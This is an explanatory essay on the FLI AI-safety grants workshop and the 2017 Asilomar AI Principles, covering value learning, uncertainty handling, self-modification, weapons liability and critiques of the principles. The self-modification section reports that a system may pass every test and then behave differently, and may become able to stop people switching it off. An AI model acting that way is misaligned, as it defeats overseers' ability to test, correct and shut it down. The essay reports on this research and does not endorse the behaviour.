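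Later cooperative games are far larger than the one with staples and paperclips. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses the same shared reward in an environment where the human may have any of about 10^400 goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a paper from Russell's group by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, shows a limit that no amount of computing power would remove. It studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It assumes only that the person's choices become, on average, as good as always picking the best option. An observer can then identify the best option by copying the person's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to discover how much better that option is than the others. For example, the observer may be unable to tell whether someone who always watches thrillers likes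 comedies nearly as much or hates them.

The robot in the office-supplies example needed that missing information, because it knew that the human preferred staples but not how slight the preference was. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can recover it if the person keeps choosing worse options some of the time, and if how often they do so depends in a known way on how good those options are. Value learning therefore still depends on having the right model of how people make mistakes, as Evans had argued.

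### Unfamiliar inputs

Dietterich, Liang and Ziebart worked on what a system should do when it encounters something unlike its training data. Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes "known unknowns", uncertainties a computer can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its model leaves out.

Liang's group wanted a system that would either answer correctly or return "don't know". Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, did this by having the program consider every rule that fits its training data and answer only when all of them give the same result. Their example is a program that learns to translate questions into database terms from three examples:

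- "cities in Iowa" means *city, Iowa*
- "cities in Ohio" means *city, Ohio*
- "area of Iowa" means *area, Iowa*

Nobody tells the program which word carries which meaning. Comparing the examples shows that "Iowa" and "Ohio" stand for the states. But *city* could come from "cities" or from "in", and *area* could come from "area" or from "of", which leaves four possible rules. The phrase "area of Ohio" is new, but it contains both "area" and "of", so all four rules translate it as *area, Ohio*, and the program gives that translation. For "cities of Ohio", the four rules give four different translations, so the program returns "don't know", although any English speaker would understand the phrase.

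Real problems have too many possible rules to check one by one. Khani and colleagues proved that if the program picks two rules in a suitably random way and both give the same translation, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

Khani and colleagues tested the method on 280 questions about US geography. It translated 59% of them completely, about 165 questions, and made no mistakes. The best existing system got 91.1% right, or about 255 questions, which leaves about 25 wrong. They warn that the figures are not quite comparable, but the comparison suggests that the method avoided roughly 25 errors by leaving about 115 questions unanswered. That would be worthwhile for the user in their opening example, who asks how many painkillers to take.

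The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the questions, but only if the true rule is among those the program considers. It was not among them for the geography questions, so the proof did not guarantee the perfect score the program got in that experiment. Most uses of AI are messier than translating short questions, and it would be hard to be sure any list of rules included the right one.

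Dietterich (2017) proposed adding anomaly detection before conformal prediction, an existing technique that produces a set of possible labels containing the right one with a chosen probability. That guarantee fails when the input belongs to a category missing from the training data. Dietterich's system would first test whether the input was of a known kind, then make a prediction if it was and raise an alarm if it wasn't. The proposal in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* adds that systems should monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task, to notice unexpected side effects.

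This approach gives up certainty. The test needs a threshold for how strange an input must be before it is flagged, and a low threshold produces false alarms while a high one misses real anomalies. In his slides, Dietterich listed finding a justified way to set the threshold among the work still to do. Li's detector for altered images, which he also presented at the workshop, had the same trade-off.

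Ziebart's method always gives an answer. Krakovna summarised it as "Be pessimistic!" The system assumes the worst data that would still match what it has observed, and makes the prediction that would do best against them. For example, if a medical system had learned only from adults' records, it would give very cautious probabilities for a child. When the real data are better than the worst case, as they usually are, its predictions are vaguer than necessary. But a cautious answer may be more useful than an alarm when nobody is available to respond. A self-driving car at full speed can't wait for help the way a patient can wait for a pharmacist.

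### Self-modification

Ramana Kumar and Steunebrink, who had disagreed about proofs in their proposals, spoke one after the other on the afternoon of 4 January. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) used Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, destroy, build and reprogram one another. The task was to make a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe new version.

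Their robot has two parts. A sophisticated but untrusted program, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that it is no worse than some default. A simple, trustworthy program, the verifier, checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the robot takes the action; otherwise it takes the default. This design is appealing because people need to trust only the verifier.

The obstacle from Gödel's theorem appears when the parent proposes to build a successor with the same design, because it would have to rely on whatever the successor proves. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, severely limits this reliance if both use the same proof system, because the parent can prove "this statement is true if the system can prove it" only for statements that it can already prove.

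One partial solution is to number the proof systems and have each trust only the one below it, so that system 100 trusts system 99, which trusts system 98. But every successor then has a weaker proof system than its parent, and the numbers eventually run out. Kumar's team chose another approach, called model polymorphism. Creighton explains in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019) that this means proving an action safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, without fixing the number in advance.

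By January 2017 the project had produced a formal description of Botworld, a design for the robot and part of a proof that the design was correct. Kumar thought finishing a self-improving robot looked possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. FLI had recommended $36,750 for the project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, so it was unlikely to get that far. A more basic limit is that a proof covers only what someone has defined as safe. In Botworld, safe could mean that a particular robot survives. Kumar and Fallenstein thought proofs for real AI systems were premature because nobody had a clear enough specification.

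In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) defended the alternative of small, reversible changes tested by experience, and specified that each change should add to the system without replacing anything. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, Revathi Kumar (2016) described how such a system would start from a small "seed" of code and learn from teachers, somewhat as a child does. The teachers would test whether it understood each lesson before starting the next.

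Steunebrink also used the talk to criticise draft principles from a survey. One required a self-modifying system to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system", which is close to what Kumar was trying to achieve. Steunebrink called this approach "wrong and unsafe". A newer wording required strict safety and control measures, but Steunebrink thought it still missed the main point, which was to get an AI system to understand how a chain of events could lead to an ethical violation.

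Steunebrink's method also has a serious weakness. Undoing a change to a program does not undo what the program did in the meantime, and a system can pass every test and then behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test. Steunebrink accepted part of this, warning that the teaching had to be complete before the system was powerful enough to stop someone from switching it off. That deadline is hard to meet because nobody knows when it will come. Kumar's approach would not have to meet it if it worked, but in 2017 it was far from working even for a toy robot.

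Both men then joined the other speakers and Walsh for the panel on whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Conn gives only the title and members of this panel and of that morning's panel on human-level AI, with Dietterich, Veloso, Selman and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA. Schmidhuber's views are a little easier to trace because the lightning talk slides survive. In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber (2017) cites the Gödel machine, a design he first published in 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Steunebrink was therefore arguing against an idea from his own laboratory as well as against Kumar's.

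### Weapons and liability

The governance talks on the last afternoon were about what people should do with AI systems, whether or not the technical problems had solutions. Bostrom discussed what the goals of policies for the arrival of machine intelligence should be, and Vardi presented the planned summit on jobs.

Roff was trying to define "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Krakovna's summary divides such control into tactical, operational and strategic levels, which roughly means the single attack, the campaign and the war. A weapon can be under control at one level and not at another. For example, a general may decide where and when to send a group of drones while nobody approves the individual targets. Whether that counts as human control depends on the definition, and a treaty that required human control without defining it would leave each country to choose its own.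 According to the Future of Life Institute's 2016 report, the United Nations had just decided to set up a group of government experts on these weapons, with meetings to be held in 2017.

Asaro addressed who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm. Suppose a weapon that learns from experience kills civilians. The commander did not choose the target, the manufacturer could not have predicted the choice, and there is no point in punishing the weapon. In a 2016 paper, Asaro tried to clarify what autonomy, agency and liability mean in such cases, so that harms would not go unanswered while each party blamed another. The day before, Steunebrink had argued that if an AI system learns most of its behaviour after it leaves the factory, its teachers bear more responsibility than its designers, and so do the institutions that accredit and supervise those teachers.

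## The Beneficial AI 2017 conference and the writing of the Asilomar AI Principles

The grantee workshop finished at 6 p.m. on Thursday 5 January 2017, just as the welcome reception for the main conference began. All 25 grantee speakers appear on Conn's list of attendees at Beneficial AI 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the attendance as 146 in its 2017 annual report. Conn's list has 157 names, including FLI's nine local organisers, so staff probably account for most of the difference. By either count, about one attendee in six had spoken at the workshop about an FLI-funded project.

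The other guests included Eric Schmidt of Google, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Anthony Romero, head of the American Civil Liberties Union. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that his companions in the car from the airport included a UN chemical weapons inspector, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and two computer science professors.

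FLI called its confidentiality rule the "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). According to Alexander, the rule discouraged people from reporting who said what. Most of the evidence about the discussions therefore comes from general impressions and from interviews that FLI itself published, many with people who had signed the Principles.

The programme had five half-day sessions:

| Session | Theme | Grantees speaking |
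|---|---|---|
| Friday morning | Progress since Puerto Rico in AI, economics and law | Russell |
| Friday afternoon | Automation, incomes and purpose | Vardi |
| Saturday morning | How to build human-level AI and make it robust | None |
| Saturday afternoon | Superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people | Bostrom, Russell, Selman, Ermon |
| Sunday morning | Law, policy and ethics | Roff, Wallach, Rossi |

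Russell, Bostrom and Roff gave talks, and the other five sat on panels. The full conference heard most of the grantees' results from Krakovna, who summarized the workshop in the third of five talks on Friday morning. The first breakout session began at one o'clock, after a noon lunch, so people started to discuss the draft principles only hours after hearing about the grantees' work.

### From a long list to 23 principles

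In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), FLI says that the organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI while planning the conference and listed views on how to manage it. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles. The original list contained "scores of opinions", according to a passage from FLI's website that the news site Rappler quoted at the time.

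Before the conference they sent the attendees a survey asking for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response. One change was to the principle on self-modification that Steunebrink criticised at the workshop. The newer wording in Steunebrink's slides, which called for strict safety and control measures, is almost identical to Principle 22.

At Asilomar, small groups went through the revised list. FLI calls these breakout groups, while participants remember discussing the principles over lunch, which came right before the breakout sessions on both Friday and Saturday. The groups wrote several new principles and reworded others. When they could not agree on a wording, FLI kept the competing versions.

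The discussion seems to have been more heated at some tables than at others. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and grantee, recalls in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017) that most of the principles sounded obviously reasonable and only some needed changes. Alexander's table, moderated by a Harvard philosophy professor, reached answers that afterwards seemed right. Alexander's girlfriend reported that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

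Finally, FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. FLI's account leaves out how many people answered, how much support each principle got and which ones failed.

### What a 90% threshold selects for

If all 146 attendees voted, 15 objections were enough to reject a principle. The surest way to get a principle through was therefore to remove anything that 15 people might dislike, even if the other 131 thought it was the best part. The method also counted how many people agreed without considering how much they cared, so a principle that everyone mildly approved of would pass, while one that 85% considered vital would fail.

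Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who attended, says in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that the problem was making the principles general enough for people to agree on without making them "completely empty". One example is Principle 6, under which AI systems should be safe throughout their lifetime, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Greene pointed out that "verifiably" could mean a mathematical proof, which might be impossible, or just some evidence that a good outcome is likely. People who disagree about which to require can still support the principle.

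Principle 18 is similarly cautious: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." In 2015 FLI had worked with Russell and Walsh on an open letter that opposed offensive autonomous weapons altogether, and thousands of AI researchers signed it. Someone who wants a few countries to own such weapons under strict rules could not have signed that letter but could accept Principle 18.

Some controversial subjects met the threshold. In the 2017 annual report, Tegmark wrote that the Principles had "real teeth" because they explicitly mention recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk, whereas the Puerto Rico letter had been vague. But as Gizmodo noted, developers could ignore the Principles without any consequences. Alexander reports that the attendees included prominent researchers who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence, which makes the broad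 support for a text that takes the possibility seriously interesting.

### The Principles and their signatories

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups:

- **Research Issues (1–5)** covers the aims and funding of research, relations with policymakers, and cooperation between developers. Race Avoidance asks teams to work together so that they do not cut corners on safety.
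- **Ethics and Values (6–18)** is the longest group. It includes safety, privacy, responsibility, human control and sharing the benefits of AI. Two principles on transparency say that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and that a competent human authority should be able to check its reasoning in court cases.
- **Longer-term Issues (19–23)** is about advanced AI. It asks people not to assume that AI's abilities have a particular upper limit, and to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact.

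More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to CSER, and FLI's page showed 5,720 signatures in spring 2026. A California legislature resolution, reproduced in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), gives the same total, made up of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. Either almost nobody has signed since 2023 or FLI has stopped updating the number.

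### Did the grantees' work shape the text?

It is easy to match the grantees' subjects with principles:

| Grantees' work | Related principle | What the principle leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning (Russell, Evans and others) | 10, Value Alignment | How a system should find out what people value |
| Self-modification (Kumar, Steunebrink) | 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Whether to rely on proofs or on testing |
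| Human control of weapons (Roff) | 18, AI Arms Race | What counts as human control |
| Liability for autonomous systems (Asaro) | 9, Responsibility | Who is legally liable |
| The grants program as a whole | 2, Research Funding | How much to spend |

But the table would look much the same if nobody who helped draft the Principles had read a grantee's paper. The research agenda behind the grants program already covered safety, control and liability, so concerns the same people already had could explain both the projects and the Principles.

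The wording of Research Funding probably came from another source, the organisers' own planning. It lists four questions that deserve money, and three of them are nearly the same as the descriptions of conference sessions. One is how to make AI systems robust so that they do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked", and the description of Saturday morning's session ends with almost the same words. The questions about automation and about updating legal systems also have close counterparts in the programme.

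In its account of the drafting, FLI credits reports, surveys and breakout groups, and does not mention the grantees' papers. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, had the same impression. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he calls the Principles "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals, such as those from Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House. But Lin was describing the Principles themselves, and does not claim to have seen how FLI compiled the first draft.

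Selman's interview has the best evidence on the other side. He praised the "serious technical research" at the workshop and said Russell was probably the first to bring value alignment to the forefront. This credits a grantee with the idea behind Principle 10, but Russell had been promoting the idea before the grants existed, and Selman does not connect the principle with anything presented at the workshop. CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said the centre's researchers and advisers had helped develop the Principles. CSER shared in Bostrom's grant, so some of those people may have had FLI money, but this again is evidence of who took part, not of what research they used.

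Some grantees would have written the principles differently. Francesca Rossi called Value Alignment the one "closest to my heart" but thought it should cover systems that work closely with people as well as highly autonomous ones. The published version covers only highly autonomous systems. Principle 9 assigns responsibility to "designers and builders" and does not mention the teachers Steunebrink wanted to hold responsible. Steunebrink had also objected to the newer wording on self-modification, which remained in the final version.

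The grantees' ideas reached people outside the field. Alexander, who had never programmed anything beyond a beginner's exercise, came away with a good explanation of an idea close to Russell's work. An AI system could treat its rewards as clues to what people value and account for its poor understanding of those values. It then need not resist being switched off, because the person doing so may have a good reason that the system has missed. The technical people Alexander heard thought this was possible but would require rethinking the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. None of the 23 principles mentions the idea, which was probably too specific to win 90% support.

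The grantees had more obvious influence as participants. Russell, Rossi and Selman were three of the seven members of the conference's scientific organising committee, although FLI does not say whether the committee worked on the draft. The 25 workshop speakers could have rejected any principle by voting together, since that took only 15 or 16 objections. There is no sign that they did, and people who disagreed as much as Kumar and Steunebrink were unlikely to form a bloc. The people FLI funded therefore helped to shape the Principles, but there is no good evidence that their FLI-funded research influenced the text.

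### Objections

Daniel Weld, a grantee at the University of Washington, signed the Principles but disliked the implications of Capability Caution, which advises against strong assumptions about "upper limits on future AI capabilities". As a scientist, Weld opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But Weld thought the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which could distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI to kill.

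Yampolskiy defended the principle by comparing AI safety with cryptography, where people design for the worst case. He argued that if people prepare for AI to become as capable as possible and it does not, they will still be in good shape. This is a reasonable way to design a code, but it doesn't answer Weld's concern about what else people could do with the same time and attention. Preparing for the worst case does harm if it takes much of either away from other work.

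Selman took the principle to mean that nobody should assume either that AI will surpass people or that it won't. That is a sensible position, but the principle warns only against assuming that progress will stop, not against assuming that it will continue. Weld was therefore right that it leans in one direction, although it makes no claim about when superhuman AI might arrive.

Lin had a more technical worry about the principle on risks, which calls for planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%. If it would kill the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss is 75 lives. If it would also prevent a trillion future people from existing, and those people count equally, the expected loss is more than 10,000. Two people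 could accept the principle and the probability and still disagree widely about how much to spend. Lin also told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar talked a lot about value alignment but hardly discussed which values they meant.

Other critics objected to who attended. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares the conference with a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where about 140 scientists, joined by a few lawyers and journalists, met to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on their recommendations. Many scientists regard this as a model of responsible self-regulation, but Blue and Hogan think it let experts decide which questions mattered and left the public to accept the answers. They consider the 2017 meeting worse because many of those present had a financial interest in AI.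 Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, had warned that the approach would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

Their paper is unreliable on some details. It gives the attendance as over 1,000 and names Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, among those conspicuously absent, but Whittaker is on FLI's list. It also argues that the Principles favour distant dangers over present harms, although only five of the 23 come under Longer-term Issues. The main objection still holds, because FLI chose the participants and the public had no part in the drafting. FLI later invited public comments on each principle in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, but the text was already finished.

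FLI had invited Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI ethics, to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), Hibbard refused to sign the Principles because they did not require developers to tell the public what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. Without this requirement, Hibbard argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the vaguer principles fairly. Hibbard thought an invitation would have provided a chance to argue for the requirement. It seems unlikely that it would have won the necessary 90% support, since many attendees came from companies with trade secrets to protect.

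Alexander called most of the principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them, but he thought the meeting was wildly successful at making AI safety respectable. One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on the subject. It included the story of a young researcher who had studied AI safety in secret for fear of a professor's reaction, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Eminent people applauded the call, and others talked about the "lucrative grants" they had received. Everyone could then see everyone else agreeing that the subject was serious, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

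If Alexander is right, the grantees may have mattered most because they showed that serious researchers could get money and recognition for this work. His view is one attendee's impression, but Selman also thought agreement about the importance of safety had grown dramatically since Puerto Rico.

Greene gave a better reason for writing down platitudes. Nobody yet knew which company or country would be first to build very powerful AI, so most people could still agree that it should benefit everyone. Once someone had it, they would have a selfish reason to disagree. Greene compared this to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose fair rules because they do not know what position they will have in society. But people already had some idea of who might be first in January 2017, and the leaders of several of the most likely companies were at the conference. Lin pointed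 out that the United States had generally followed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines without joining it. But a norm is useful only if people can tell when someone breaks it, and a landmine is much easier to identify than a failure to make AI "beneficial".

### Later endorsements and FLI's change of approach

California's legislature gave the Principles their best-known official endorsement. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the state Assembly passed a resolution supporting them on 25 June 2018, and the Senate followed on 30 August. Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the endorsement historic but acknowledges that the Principles create no enforceable rules.

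Legislators tried to renew the endorsement in 2023. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the new resolution passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 and went to a Senate committee, with no later vote. AGORA, a database of AI policies, marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the legislative session, so the resolution probably expired. An analysis for the California Assembly described the Principles as meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. None of the 23 principles mentions profits, which suggests that supporters could easily read their own priorities into the text.

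In April 2026, a different conference at the same site produced another set of Asilomar principles, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). More than 100 experts took part in the discussions, but the conference's secretariat adopted the principles itself.

FLI has since moved from asking for good conduct to asking for prohibitions. In its open letter of March 2023, it quoted the Asilomar principle on the importance of advanced AI, said that nobody was planning for it adequately, and called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Asilomar Principles had allowed superintelligence as long as it served widely shared ideals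 and all of humanity. The 2025 statement has 106,385 signatures on FLI's website, about 19 times as many as the Principles. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to set binding limits.
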